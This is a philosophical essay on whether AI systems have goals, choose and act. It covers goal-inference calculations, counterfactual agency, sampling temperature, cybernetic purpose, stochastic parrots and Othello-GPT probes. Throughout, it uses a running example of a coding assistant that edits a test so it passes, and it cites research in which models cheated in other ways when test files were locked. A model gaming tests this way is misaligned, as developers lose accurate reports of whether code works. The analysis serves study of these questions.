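Interpretationism is vague about how well a goal has to predict behaviour. Orseau and colleagues replace this standard with a calculation that compares two kinds of description. They use "device" for a system described by a rule from inputs to outputs, with no goal mentioned. They describe an agent by a goal and assume that it mostly does what best serves that goal.

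The calculation was tested on a small simulated maze, where a triangle moves up, down, left or right one cell at a time and four balloons of different colours stay in fixed places. Each device follows a rule that depends only on its last move and what is in the cell ahead (a wall, empty space or one of the four balloons). This makes 4 × 6 = 24 situations with four possible moves in each, so there are 4²⁴ different rules, or about 280 trillion. Each agent heads for one of the balloons by the quickest route, but may make mistakes.

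An observer who sees only the triangle's path does not know which rule or goal is the right one, and so averages over all of them. Let P(path | d) be the probability of the path if the triangle follows rule d, and P(path | u) its probability if the triangle pursues goal u. Each rule and each goal has a weight w, and the weights within each group add up to 1. The averages are

M_device = Σ w_d · P(path | d)

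M_agent = Σ w_u · P(path | u)

Orseau and colleagues give the two groups equal probability at the start. Bayes' rule, which updates probabilities in the light of evidence, then gives

P(agent | path) = M_agent / (M_device + M_agent)

M_device and M_agent are tiny, so it is easier to compare their negative logarithms, −ln M, measured in nats. The description with the lower value gave the path a higher probability, and each extra nat divides the probability by about 2.7.

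| Path | Cost as device | Cost as agent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device, almost certainly |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent, probability about 0.999 |
| To a balloon by a slow route | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent, almost certainly |
| At random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, probability 0.92 |
| Towards one balloon, then another (agents keep one goal) | 64.5 | 92.1 | Device, almost certainly |
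| The same path (agents may switch goals) | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent, almost certainly |

When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the agent description was 6.85 nats shorter than the device description. The path was therefore e^6.85, or about 940, times as probable under the agent description, which puts the probability of an agent at 940/941, or about 0.999.

The observer has to learn a device's rule from the triangle's path, so the rule predicts moves better as situations recur. The first time a situation arises, each of the four moves has a probability of 1/4. If the triangle goes left, the probability of left rises to 2/5 the next time that situation arises, and to 3/6 the time after if it goes left again. When the triangle runs in circles, the same few situations keep recurring, so its moves soon become easy to predict. When it is on its way to a balloon, a goal is more useful because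 it predicts what the triangle will do in situations it has not met before.

Suppose a path has 20 steps, only one move is best at each step, and the triangle always makes it. Given the right goal, the path has a probability of 1/21, averaged over all possible error rates. The observer also has to allow for four possible goals, so the overall average is at least 1/84, which is a negative log probability of at most 4.4 nats. Guessing every move at random would give 20 × ln 4, or 27.7 nats.

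The allowance for mistakes matters because people often act irrationally, and the philosopher Stephen Stich objected that a strategy assuming rationality can't predict them when they do. In the maze, the triangle on the slow route took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away. The agent description still made this path almost 100,000 times as probable as the device description did, because even a wasteful route to a distant balloon is hard to explain with a rule about the next cell.

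If an observer gave each direction a probability of 1/4 at every step, encoding the 100 steps of the random path would take 100 × ln 4, or 138.6 nats, which is less than with either description. By Dennett's test, then, neither description captures a real pattern. The 0.92 means only that the device description fits the path less poorly than the other, since the calculation assumes that every path comes from one of the two.

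For the path with a change of goal, the result depends heavily on which agents the observer considers. The triangle heads for one balloon, then turns towards another before arriving. If every agent keeps the same goal throughout, much of the path looks like a series of mistakes, and the device description is about a trillion times as probable. Orseau and colleagues then let the agents switch goals occasionally, with a probability of 1/(t + 1) at step t. The negative log probability of the same path under the agent description fell from 92.1 to 30.3 nats, which made the agent description more probable than the device description.

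The developer in the shop example could reach opposite verdicts in the same way. If the only goal on the developer's list is to get the delivery charges right, changing the test looks like a mistake. If the developer adds making the test pass to the list, the edit makes sense. But the weights have to add up to 1, so adding goals until one fits leaves less weight for each.

Orseau and colleagues also discuss AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. One of its parts, a neural network, plays at a high level without looking ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is very short. By this reasoning, a system that only reacts to its input, which could include a language model, can still be easier to explain by a goal. But the short description helps only an observer who can work out which moves are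 likely to win. In the maze, too, the observer works out the best routes separately, and the agent's score in nats does not include this work.

### Whether the system would have acted differently

The calculation uses only what a system actually does, so *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) objects that it may mistake luck for a goal. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe stops the water perfectly, but it isn't trying to. The paper adds that the calculation doesn't work in very simple cases. If a system makes just one choice between two options, the description of its behaviour is already so short that mentioning a goal can't shorten it.

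"Discovering Agents" defines an agent as a system that would have adapted its behaviour if its actions had affected the world differently. For example, a firm would probably change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock in a pipe is not an agent under this definition, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

They illustrate the definition with a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with a probability of only 0.75 and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

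0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it goes left, the chance is 0.30. Now suppose that experimenters start putting the cheese on the left with a probability of 0.9, and that the mouse has enough trials to learn this. The two chances are now reversed. If the mouse starts going left, it has adapted to the change. If it keeps going right, it may never have been after the cheese.

Further experiments can distinguish the mouse's goal from its means. The experimenters could place the cheese so that the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets any. If the mouse then stops adapting to changes in the ice, its position mattered to it only as a way of getting the cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that a procedure built from such experiments correctly identifies the decisions and goals in a system only under certain assumptions. One is that every agent responds to each change in the best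 possible way, which real mice and people can't do.

The definition can change a judgement about safety. Some researchers had proposed that a content recommender should aim for the clicks predicted by a model of the user, rather than for actual clicks, so that it would have no incentive to change people's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers usually build such a model from records of past clicks. If the recommendations had affected people's opinions differently, those records would have been different, and so would the model and the system's later recommendations. By their test, the system may still be influencing opinions in a goal-directed way.

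Whether a trained system is an agent depends on whether one counts the process that created it as part of the system. Suppose somebody changes a heater so that it cools the room. A thermostat will not adapt, so it is not an agent by itself. But its designers would probably have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about reinforcement learning. The training process is an agent because it would have produced different behaviour if actions had had different effects. The finished system is generally not an agent, because it no longer learns.

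A coding assistant with fixed weights might still count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues count people as agents because people usually adapt when they learn, often just by being told, that their actions have different consequences. The assistant may adapt in the same way. If it stops editing a test because of a message that the system restores the original, it has adapted without new training. The objection that its weights already determined this response would also count against people, because the state of a person's brain helps determine how they respond to news.

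The developer could treat the message either as one more input to an unchanged policy or as telling the assistant that its actions now have different effects. Kenton and colleagues accept that the verdict depends on how the observer models the system. Their example is a reinforcement-learning system with a critic, which predicts rewards, and an actor, which chooses actions using those predictions. A detailed model contains two agents with different goals, and a coarser one contains a single agent that seeks reward.

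### The objection that too much counts as an agent

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), David Chalmers accepts that thermostats have goals in some sense, even if they have no beliefs, desires or consciousness. He doesn't think this makes it pointless to talk about goals in AI systems. Even if somebody could predict everything an AI system does without mentioning goals, he argues, the prediction would not explain why the system did it.

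Jonathan Bennett suggests a stricter test in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. An animal may look for food in many ways, in response to different sights and smells. Bennett doubts that a physiological description would reveal anything common to these activities but absent from the rest of the animal's behaviour. The goal of finding food unites them. A thermostat's behaviour has no such variety, because one simple mechanism explains all of it. The case for explaining the coding assistant by a goal is stronger, since it might get a test to pass by repairing the program, editing the test, or recognising the test and returning the expected answer.

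The problem also affects the formal definitions. Orseau and colleagues consider extending their calculation to all possible rules and goals, with lower weights for rules that take a long time to compute. They warn that everything might then look like an agent, because the agent description isn't penalized for the computation needed to find the best action. To correct for this, they double the penalty on the length of the goal. The correction is reasonable, but the size of the penalty is a choice, and whether borderline cases like the thermostat count as agents partly depends on it.

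Kenton and colleagues exclude the thermostat itself, but many more systems qualify as agents when they include the process that created the system. Suppose birds eat the moths that stand out against tree bark. If the bark became darker, dark moths would survive more often, and the population would darken over generations. By the reasoning they apply to the thermostat, the moth population together with natural selection is an agent, because the population's colouring adapts when the effects of that colouring change. They might accept this, since they say that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them, but neither the individual moths nor the population decided to become darker.

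In 1981, Ned Block used a thought experiment to challenge any test of intelligence based on behaviour alone. He imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to a certain length and looks up each answer. An observer could predict the machine very well by crediting it with beliefs, and it would even adapt to news, because its list would include suitable replies. Yet Block denied that it had any intelligence. An interpretationist can reply that nobody could build such a list, since it would need far more entries than there are atoms in the universe. Language models are much too small to store every conversation, so in practice they can't be machines of this kind. The theoretical objection remains, because if Block's machine would lack beliefs, having beliefs can't just mean being predictable by someone who assumes you have them.

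This is therefore a strong objection to treating any of these tests as proof that a system acts for reasons in Davidson's sense, but a weaker objection to the claim that a system has goals to some degree. We can predict a thermostat almost as well without referring to goals, but we would lose most of our ability to predict a chess computer.

### The objection from new situations

Newly hatched sea turtles crawl from their nests to the water. On a dark beach, an observer can predict their path well by assuming that they want to reach the sea. Near a road with street lamps, many crawl inland because they head for the brightest part of the horizon, which on a dark beach is usually over the water. Observations from dark beaches alone, however many, could not have shown whether the goal or the rule would predict the turtles' path near the road.

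Past predictive success doesn't explain why a system should pursue the same goal in new conditions. If the triangle in the maze reached the same balloon a hundred times, the agent description would become overwhelmingly probable. But if the balloon never moved, the triangle could be repeating a memorised route. The calculation can't distinguish these cases because the only rules it compares are for devices that react to their last move and the next cell, and a memorised route isn't one of them.

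As *AI Wellbeing* explains, interpretationists consider how a system is disposed to act, including what it would do in situations that have not arisen. They can therefore reply that the turtles never simply wanted to reach the sea, since the turtles would have crawled inland if there had been lamps. This reply answers the example but makes the theory harder to apply, because an observer has seen only some of the ways in which a system is disposed to act and needs a reason to expect that the others will fit the same goal.

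The definition by Kenton and colleagues does better here, because testing it means changing the effects of a system's actions. A turtle that kept heading for the lamps after the sea was no longer in that direction would fail the test. But each experiment covers only the changes somebody thought to make, and the definition does not explain what enables a system to adapt.

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) argues that a system that keeps choosing well across a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned a model of what causes what there. One of its procedures recovers facts about the environment from the system's choices alone, by mixing two changes in varying proportions and finding the proportion at which the system's best choice flips. If a system has learned such a model, we have some reason to expect it to cope with a further change of a similar kind.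 Success in familiar conditions doesn't give us that reason, because a fixed habit can also produce that success.

Researchers can also look inside the system for whatever guides its behaviour. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein examine whether language models have internal representations and whether they are disposed to act in the right ways. If the triangle's moves depended on an internal record of the balloon's position, this would explain why it should change course when the balloon moves. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that current methods of finding belief-like states inside language models are too fragile to support such conclusions, and that researchers should rely on behaviour instead. This is a reason to check internal findings against behaviour, but the problem of the turtles arises for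 behavioural evidence too.

In the shop example, "the assistant wants the test to pass" and "the assistant edits the test after two failures" fit the session equally well. The second description would no longer fit if the assistant cheated in another way once the test file was locked, as some models did in work by Zhong and colleagues. But a longer rule, learned in training and listing the usual ways of cheating, would still fit. To distinguish that rule from a goal, the developer would have to block every way of passing the test except one that never occurred in training, and see whether the assistant finds it.

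## Can a system choose if its output is either fixed or random?

Someone can accept that a goal predicts the coding assistant's behaviour and still deny that the assistant chose to edit the test. The weights and the text of the session fix the probability of every possible next token. The output is therefore fixed too if the software always takes the most probable token, and depends partly on luck if the software draws a token at random. Neither a fixed output nor a partly random one looks like a choice. Philosophers have long raised the same problem about people, whose decisions also seem to follow either from earlier causes or from chance.

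### Three claims in "it is only a machine"

People who say that an AI system is only a machine may mean that its output is determined, that none of its parts chooses anything, or that somebody designed it. Any of these can be true without the others, and they have different consequences for human agency.

Determinism is the claim that the state of a system at one time fixes its later states. A device that prints random numbers by counting radioactive decays works mechanically, through organised parts, but on the usual reading of quantum physics nothing fixes its output in advance. A single particle in empty space would have a fixed future under Newton's laws, although it has no parts to organise.

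If determinism excludes agency, and the state of people's brains and surroundings fixes what they do, then people are not agents either. Many philosophers deny that determinism excludes agency. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, cites a survey in which almost 60% of professional philosophers described themselves as compatibilists, meaning that they think free will is compatible with determinism. Someone who disagrees can consistently hold that people are free and deterministic programs aren't, but they then have to show that human decisions are neither determined nor merely a matter of luck.

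The claim about parts also applies to people. Malcolm, in *The Conceivability of Mechanism*, asks whether we can conceive of a theory that gives complete causal explanations of human movements without mentioning any purpose. Such a theory would explain why a man walked across a room without regard to whether he meant to open a window. No such theory exists yet, but cells already appear to choose nothing. In a passage that List quotes, Dennett describes a person as roughly a hundred trillion cells, each a mindless mechanism. If mindless parts ruled out choice, nobody without some non-physical ingredient would ever have chosen anything. A critic can still argue that the assistant's parts are organised in the wrong way, but that is a different claim, and the critic would have to say what the right organisation is.

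Unlike people, the assistant was designed, but a designer's intentions don't determine what a system aims at. *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby, 2024) discusses theories on which a self-regulating device could have a goal even if it came about by accident, and a weapon could be organised to kill innocent people even if its designer didn't intend this. The developers of the model in the shop example presumably didn't want it to rewrite tests either.

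People don't choose their genes or their upbringing. List points out that nobody controls everything that shaped their character, and that judges don't require such control before they hold someone responsible. Deliberate manipulation may still affect responsibility. If a neuroscientist secretly implanted a desire in someone overnight, we might hesitate to blame that person for acting on it the next day. We would still say that the person chose to act, but we wouldn't say so if the neuroscientist had moved the person's arm by remote control.

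### What temperature changes

The random draw is easy to separate from the rest of the calculation. Before there are any probabilities, the model computes a score zᵢ for each possible next token i. A formula then turns the scores into probabilities, using the temperature T:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

In other words, pᵢ is proportional to exp(zᵢ/T), and the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1.

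Suppose that after the second failed run only two tokens have a real chance. One leads back to the program and has a score of 2, and the other leads to the test file and has a score of 1. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by exp(2/T) gives the probability of returning to the program:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−1/T))

| Temperature | Back to the program | To the test file |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
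| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Approaching 0 | Approaching 1 | Approaching 0 |

At a temperature of exactly 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software just takes the token with the highest score.

The scores are 2 and 1 in every row. If the assistant weighs its options at this step, it does so when it computes the scores, before the random draw. Adding or removing the draw therefore doesn't change whether that calculation was a choice. The temperature does affect where a long session ends up, because different draws produce different text, from which the assistant then computes different scores. But for any given text, the scores are the same at every temperature.

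The randomness is often only apparent, because software usually computes its "random" numbers from a starting number called a seed. Someone who knew the seed could in principle predict every draw. It would be odd if whether the assistant chose its words depended on whether anyone knew the seed.

Chance plays a similar part in human decisions. A woman who likes two bookshops equally may toss a coin to pick one. She chooses to toss the coin and accept the result, but the coin does not choose anything. She would be just as free if she went to the nearer shop instead.

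A predictable action can still be a choice. For example, List dislikes alcoholic drinks and always orders a non-alcoholic one at restaurants. His friends can predict the order because they know his preference, but he could still have ordered wine. At a temperature near 0, the assistant would also do the same thing whenever it received the same text. Whether this resembles List's order depends on why one token scored higher than the other.

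### Purpose as feedback

If fixed behaviour can still have a purpose, at least one part of the intentional description is compatible with determinism. Three scientists, including Wiener and Bigelow, argued during the Second World War that fixed behaviour can have a purpose. Wiener and Bigelow had tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project failed, but Pickering explains in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that it led Wiener to think of purpose in terms of systems that reduce the gap between how things are and a target.

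Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, call behaviour purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation to something else. They say that not all machines are purposeful in this sense. A clock moves in an orderly way but doesn't move towards any final condition. A gun may serve somebody's purpose, but someone can also fire it at random. A target-seeking torpedo is purposeful because reaching the target is built into how it works.

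The torpedo uses negative feedback, which means that the remaining error controls the next movement. In a simple case, let g be the target, xₜ the position at step t, and k the fraction of the error that the machine corrects at each step:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + k(g − xₜ)

The new error is then (1 − k) times the old one. If k is 0.5, an error of 8 shrinks to 4, then 2, then 1. If k is 2.5, the machine overcorrects, and the error goes from 8 to −12, then 18, then −27. Rosenblueth and his co-authors noticed the same pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain. When such a patient carries a glass of water to the mouth, the hand swings more and more widely until the water spills. They suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control this kind of feedback.

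They reserve "teleological", the traditional word for explanation by purposes, for behaviour that feedback controls. A snake's strike at a frog doesn't qualify, because it is too fast for the snake to correct. On their account teleology is compatible with determinism, since the torpedo and the clock may both follow fixed laws. Older accounts seemed to conflict with determinism because they treated the goal as a cause that comes later than its effect. Feedback involves no such cause, because the torpedo responds to the target's current position rather than to a future explosion.

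By this definition, the coding assistant's session was purposeful. Each test run showed the difference between the program's output and the expected value, and the next edit depended on that result. A reply that a model writes in one go, without tools, is more like the snake's strike, although later tokens do depend on earlier ones.

Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, objected that Rosenblueth and Wiener's definitions were too broad. They define behaviour as any change of an object in relation to its surroundings, so a parked car would "behave" whenever a bus drove past. He also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate object without tacitly bringing in human purposes. Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* by asking him to imagine a car pursuing a man to run him down. They asked what important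 difference it would make to an analysis of the car's behaviour whether a person was driving or sensors and controls were guiding it.

Taylor eventually answered in terms of belief and desire. He used these terms broadly enough that a man whose chair collapses believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about the chair. By that standard the human driver has a purpose, and the guided car has one only if it also has a belief and a desire. The dispute is then about what beliefs and desires are, and Taylor's answer doesn't show that a machine can't have them.

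Failure is a harder problem for the feedback theory than the parked car is. Tugby asks what distinguishes a system that has a goal but never reaches it, such as a machine that always overshoots its target, from one that has no goal. If a cat crouches at a mousehole and nothing comes out, its crouching fits the goal of catching a bird as well as the goal of catching a mouse. The natural reply is that the cat would have chased a mouse if one had appeared. But it might not have if a dog had appeared too. Adding "unless something distracts the cat from its goal" would make the definition circular, since it would use the idea of a goal to define having one.

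Tugby concludes that it is difficult to find a definition of this kind that is informative, isn't circular and has no counterexamples. He explores the idea that being directed at a goal is a real property of some complex systems that can't be defined in other terms. Fulda (2017) argued that agency can't be defined in causal and mechanical terms without circularity. If these arguments succeed, purpose is more than feedback. But they don't show that machines lack purposes, because something made entirely of mechanical parts may have a property that can't be defined in mechanical terms. For example, computers play chess openings, although nobody has defined "chess opening" in terms of voltages.

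A torpedo with a purpose still doesn't seem to choose, because it closes in on its target without considering whether to sink the ship. To decide whether a language model can choose, we need to know what choosing requires beyond having a goal. Two recent arguments support opposite answers.

### The argument that sampling is not choosing

*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, a paper listed by the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, argues that language models are not moral agents. Its argument has five premises:

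1. An agent is morally responsible only if it can commit itself to what it says and does. For this, its states must have aboutness of their own, and it must regard its actions as its own.
2. This capacity is the kind of free will that matters for responsibility.
3. Probabilities that a model has learned from data, and that lead from its inputs to its outputs, describe its operation completely.
4. The model's aboutness is derived from people, no reasons guide its outputs, and it does not own them as commitments.
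5. The variation that comes from random sampling is neither choice nor authorship.

The paper concludes that language models lack the agency and free will that responsibility requires. Its premise about sampling is right, as the temperature formula shows, but that premise only counts against the view that randomness makes a model free. The conclusion rests mainly on the paper's claims about aboutness, reasons and commitment.

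Those claims need support beyond the fact that the model computes probabilities. A complete and accurate table could give the probability of everything a person might say in any situation, and the person would still have reasons. The paper replies to compatibilists that statistical correlations govern a model's behaviour, so the model is not responding to reasons. But behaviour can follow statistical correlations and also be a response to reasons. If the assistant reliably stops editing a test when it learns that the system will restore it, that is a statistical correlation, and we would take the same pattern in a person as evidence that they had responded to a reason.

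The paper's example about promises is stronger. In one context a model may generate the claim that people ought to keep their promises, and in another it may generate a justification for breaking them. According to the paper, the model cannot reconcile the two statements or treat either as binding.

People contradict themselves too, but they usually feel pressure to withdraw one of the statements when somebody points it out. A language model can also revise its answer if both statements are in the text it receives, so it is too strong to say that it has "no capacity to reconcile" them. If the statements come from separate sessions with no shared memory, the model cannot compare them, and Goldstein and Lederman would attribute them to two different agents.

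But a system can withdraw a statement without ever having been bound by it. A developer could check whether an assistant is bound by what it says by asking it to promise not to change any tests, then giving it a long task where changing one would be the easiest way to finish. If the promise influences later steps no more than any other sentence of similar length, the assistant has only produced the words of a commitment. If the promise still influences the assistant's steps when the task becomes difficult, that would be some evidence against the paper's premise, though the developer's request might be causing the effect instead.

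Even if the argument succeeded, it would leave much of the question open. Responsibility requires more than action does. A cat stalking a bird acts, but nobody thinks it is morally responsible for the bird's death. The paper defines a demanding kind of agency and argues that language models lack it. It then denies that they have genuine agency at all, a step that would also exclude the cat.

### Choice at the level of the agent

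List starts from what courts and ordinary people look for when they ask whether somebody acted freely. They distinguish someone who commits a crime after planning it from a sleepwalker who causes harm by accident, and they don't ask whether either of them could break the laws of physics. List proposes that a person or an AI system has free will if and only if it meets three conditions:

- **Intentional agency.** It can act towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
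- **Alternative possibilities.** There are different courses of action that it could take.
- **Causal control.** Its beliefs, desires and intentions are what make the difference to its actions.

List tests whether a system is an intentional agent by asking whether explaining it as one works better than explaining it in other ways. He takes this method from Dennett, who defines an agent as a system that is best explained this way. List treats the success of the explanation only as evidence of agency, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but doesn't give them the ability.

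List argues that a system can meet his second condition even if its present state fixes what it does next, because what is possible depends on how finely we describe the state. Suppose a device has four detailed states, a, b, c and d, and a fixed rule takes a to c and b to d. In a coarser description, we could call both a and b "undecided", c "repair" and d "edit". A device in state a can only go to c, but a device described only as "undecided" can go to "repair" or "edit", even though the rule involves no chance.

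The coding assistant fits this pattern, because the description "an assistant that wants a test to pass and has failed twice" covers a very large number of different session texts. Even at a temperature of 0, some of these texts lead to another repair and others to an edit of the test. According to List, explanations by beliefs and goals belong at this coarser level, so an agent's alternatives must also be at that level. He argues that such explanations already presuppose alternatives. For example, a political scientist who explains why someone voted for a party assumes that the voter could have voted for another one.

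A tossed coin also has two possible outcomes if we describe it coarsely, and List says the point about levels holds for systems in general. His alternatives therefore amount to choice only in something that is already an intentional agent. At a temperature of 0, the assistant in its exact state could only have edited the test. If determinism holds, a person in an exact brain state could also have acted in only one way. List has shown a useful sense in which both could have done otherwise, but his account does not give people or machines two possible futures from exactly the same state, which some readers think freedom requires.

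Causal control is easier to test. A mental state makes the difference to an action if the person would not have acted without it, and would still have acted with it in other, similar circumstances. When List raises his arm to vote "yes" in a committee, his intention to vote "yes" passes this test. The exact state of his neurons does not, because his arm would have gone up even if a few neurons had fired differently. We can test whether the coding assistant's edits vary with what it is trying to achieve or with details that should be irrelevant, such as the order of two sentences in the instruction.

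In the work by Zhong and colleagues, GPT-5 almost stopped cheating under a stricter instruction. That instruction also included directions for handling faulty tests, and a system whose goals controlled its actions should respond to those directions. The result therefore doesn't by itself show that wording controls the model.

List does not credit a thermostat or a simple chess computer with free will. He notes that we could describe the chess computer by a fixed rule leading from each position to the next, without mentioning choice. He concedes in a footnote that if we can state that rule only by saying which move scores best on the program's own measure, our description may still involve choosing. In general, he thinks we should attribute free will only where viewing the system as a choosing agent is clearly the better explanation. He thinks the attribution may be justified where a system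 is too complex for other explanations to be practicable.

The result of List's test therefore depends partly on what researchers know. If they understood a model's internal workings better, they might have less need to explain its behavior by goals, even though the model hadn't changed. List can say that only the evidence would have changed, since he doesn't define agency by our explanations. But then a system that is too complicated for us to explain without goals might still not be an agent, and complexity alone is weak evidence that it is one.

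List's aim is to set out the three conditions, which he thinks are a matter of degree. He does not claim that any current AI system meets all three, but he reports that Martela (2025) claims this of certain agents built on language models.

List and *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Neither holds that randomness produces choice or that a program is unfree simply because it is deterministic. Some of the remaining disagreement is about the word "free". List separates free will from moral responsibility, which he says also requires a capacity for moral thought. Great apes plausibly have free will in his sense, although they largely lack that capacity. He could therefore accept that no language model is morally responsible and still hold that some choose.

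List and the paper disagree about what would show that a system has beliefs and goals. For List, we have good evidence that the coding assistant really has such states if they explain its behaviour clearly better than any alternative. The paper treats that explanatory success as a convenience for the people making predictions. It also requires that the states mean something to the assistant itself, which it says no pattern of inputs and outputs could establish. The experiments with locked files and restored tests could therefore persuade List that the assistant chose to edit the test, but not someone who accepts the paper's requirement.

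## Can a system trained to predict text act?

Someone who accepts that a deterministic or partly random system can choose may still doubt that a predictor can. The coding assistant's model got most of its abilities from predicting text that people had written. A weather forecast can be excellent without affecting the weather, and a language model may likewise seem only to forecast what a developer would type.

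### The prediction objective

In pretraining, an optimisation program adjusts the weights w to reduce a number known as the loss. For a text of T tokens, the loss is

L(w) = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁ ; w)

where the sum runs over all T tokens. If a text has two tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, the loss is 0.69 + 1.39 = 2.08. If it gives each of them 0.8, the loss is only 0.45. Over a large collection of text, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each token really follows each beginning.

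The pretraining loss has no term for truth, readers or consequences. If people write a certain falsehood more often than the corresponding truth, a model lowers its loss by assigning the falsehood a higher probability. The training text is also already written, so the model's outputs during pretraining don't affect what comes next.

### Stochastic parrots

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system can't learn meaning from form alone, where form is the marks or sounds of a language. In their thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything on land, but it learns which replies usually follow which messages, then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the islanders. It handles small talk well. Then a bear attacks the other islander, who asks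 how to defend herself with some sticks. The octopus can't help because it doesn't know what bears and sticks are.

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) applies this reasoning to large language models. It describes a model as stitching together forms from its training data according to how they tend to combine, "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". People who talk to each other intend to convey something, and each keeps track of what the other knows. Readers assume the same of any text in a language they speak, so they find intentions in text that has none behind it. In one case the paper describes, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after translation software turned his Arabic Facebook post, "good morning", into "attack them" in Hebrew.

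The argument is hard to dismiss when read as a claim about evidence. The people who wrote the training text had reasons for what they wrote, and pretraining makes a model's output resemble that text, so we should expect the output to look like the work of someone with reasons, whether or not the model has any. Suppose the coding assistant writes, "I changed the test because the expected value was out of date." Developers often write such sentences after such edits, so the sentence alone gives the shop's developer little evidence of what produced this one.

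Bender and her co-authors go further and argue that a model's text can't rest on any communicative intent, any model of the world or any model of the reader's state of mind, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. But weak evidence that a system has these things isn't evidence that it lacks them. Their conclusion assumes that a system can learn only what its data explicitly contain, and researchers can test that assumption.

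They also suggest a test for telling real communicative intent from output that somebody has merely steered towards a topic. The test is whether the system, or the organisation that deploys it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces. This is worth asking about a product, but it is a poor test of intention. The online shop may be accountable for a wrong delivery charge that nobody intended, and a three-year-old who asks for juice means what she says without being accountable for much.

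Salvaggio (2026), in *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI*, extends the description to agent systems, which he calls stochastic flocks. In these systems, several models' outputs feed into one another and the software keeps rewriting code until the code works. He concedes that they are useful and warns other critics not to mistake jokes about chatbot errors for users' everyday experience. He objects that errors accumulate unnoticed and nobody is held accountable for them. A household finance calculator could, for example, contain a fixed value that suits the single man who had it made but causes a single mother to incur overdraft fees. Salvaggio adds that nobody can document the thought process behind code "created without thinking", so people must treat the code as untrustworthy until they have verified it.

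Verifying the code is sensible advice whether or not any thinking went into it. Salvaggio takes the assumption that none did from the earlier paper, and it is harder to defend for agent systems. The octopus received only messages that people had written, while a coding assistant also receives test results, which depend on what its program does when it runs. Searle would object that these results are just more symbols, though no writer chose them.

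### What a predictor learned about a board game

The loss measures how well a model predicts, but it doesn't show how the model does so. Similarly, a pupil can pass a multiplication test by memorising the answers or by learning to multiply, and the marks don't show which the pupil did. But if the test is long and varied enough, only learning to multiply will work.

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) investigated this with Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Othello-GPT, a small language model, was trained to predict the next move in written records of games. Its vocabulary was 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. The model never received a picture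 of the board, the rules, or information about which squares are adjacent. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and another from four-fifths of a set of about 140,000 championship games, with the rest held back for checking.

The version trained on random games almost always gave its highest probability to a legal move. It might have memorised the games, so Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another version without any games that began with it. That version's top prediction on new games was illegal only 0.02% of the time.

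They then trained probes to identify whether each square was empty, black or white. A probe is a small separate program that learns to read some fact from a model's activations, the numbers the model computes on the way to its output.

| Version of the model | Top prediction illegal | Squares the best probe got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 93.29% | 25.4% |
| Championship games | 5.17% | 9.4% |
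| Random games | 0.01% | 1.7% |

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that a powerful enough probe could work out the board by itself from traces of the moves. The untrained model is a partial check on this, because its activations also carry traces of the moves and the same kind of probe did badly on them. Simpler probes, which can only add up weighted activations, at first got at least 20% of the squares wrong even in the trained models. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that this was because the model records each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. A simple probe can read the board accurately in those terms.

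In the most important experiment, Li and colleagues changed the activations until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour, then let the model finish its calculation. They had to repeat the change at each later layer (stage of the calculation) because the model partly restored the original board. The model then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, including some that were illegal in the actual game. So the model was using the record of the board to predict moves.

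Later studies support the finding but also show its limits. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) trained seven language models on the game and concluded that all of them had learned the layout of the board. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) measured the total probability Othello-GPT gave to illegal moves, instead of checking only its top prediction. The total rose as games went on and reached 7.1% at the 58th move, so about one in fourteen moves sampled from these probabilities at that point would be illegal.

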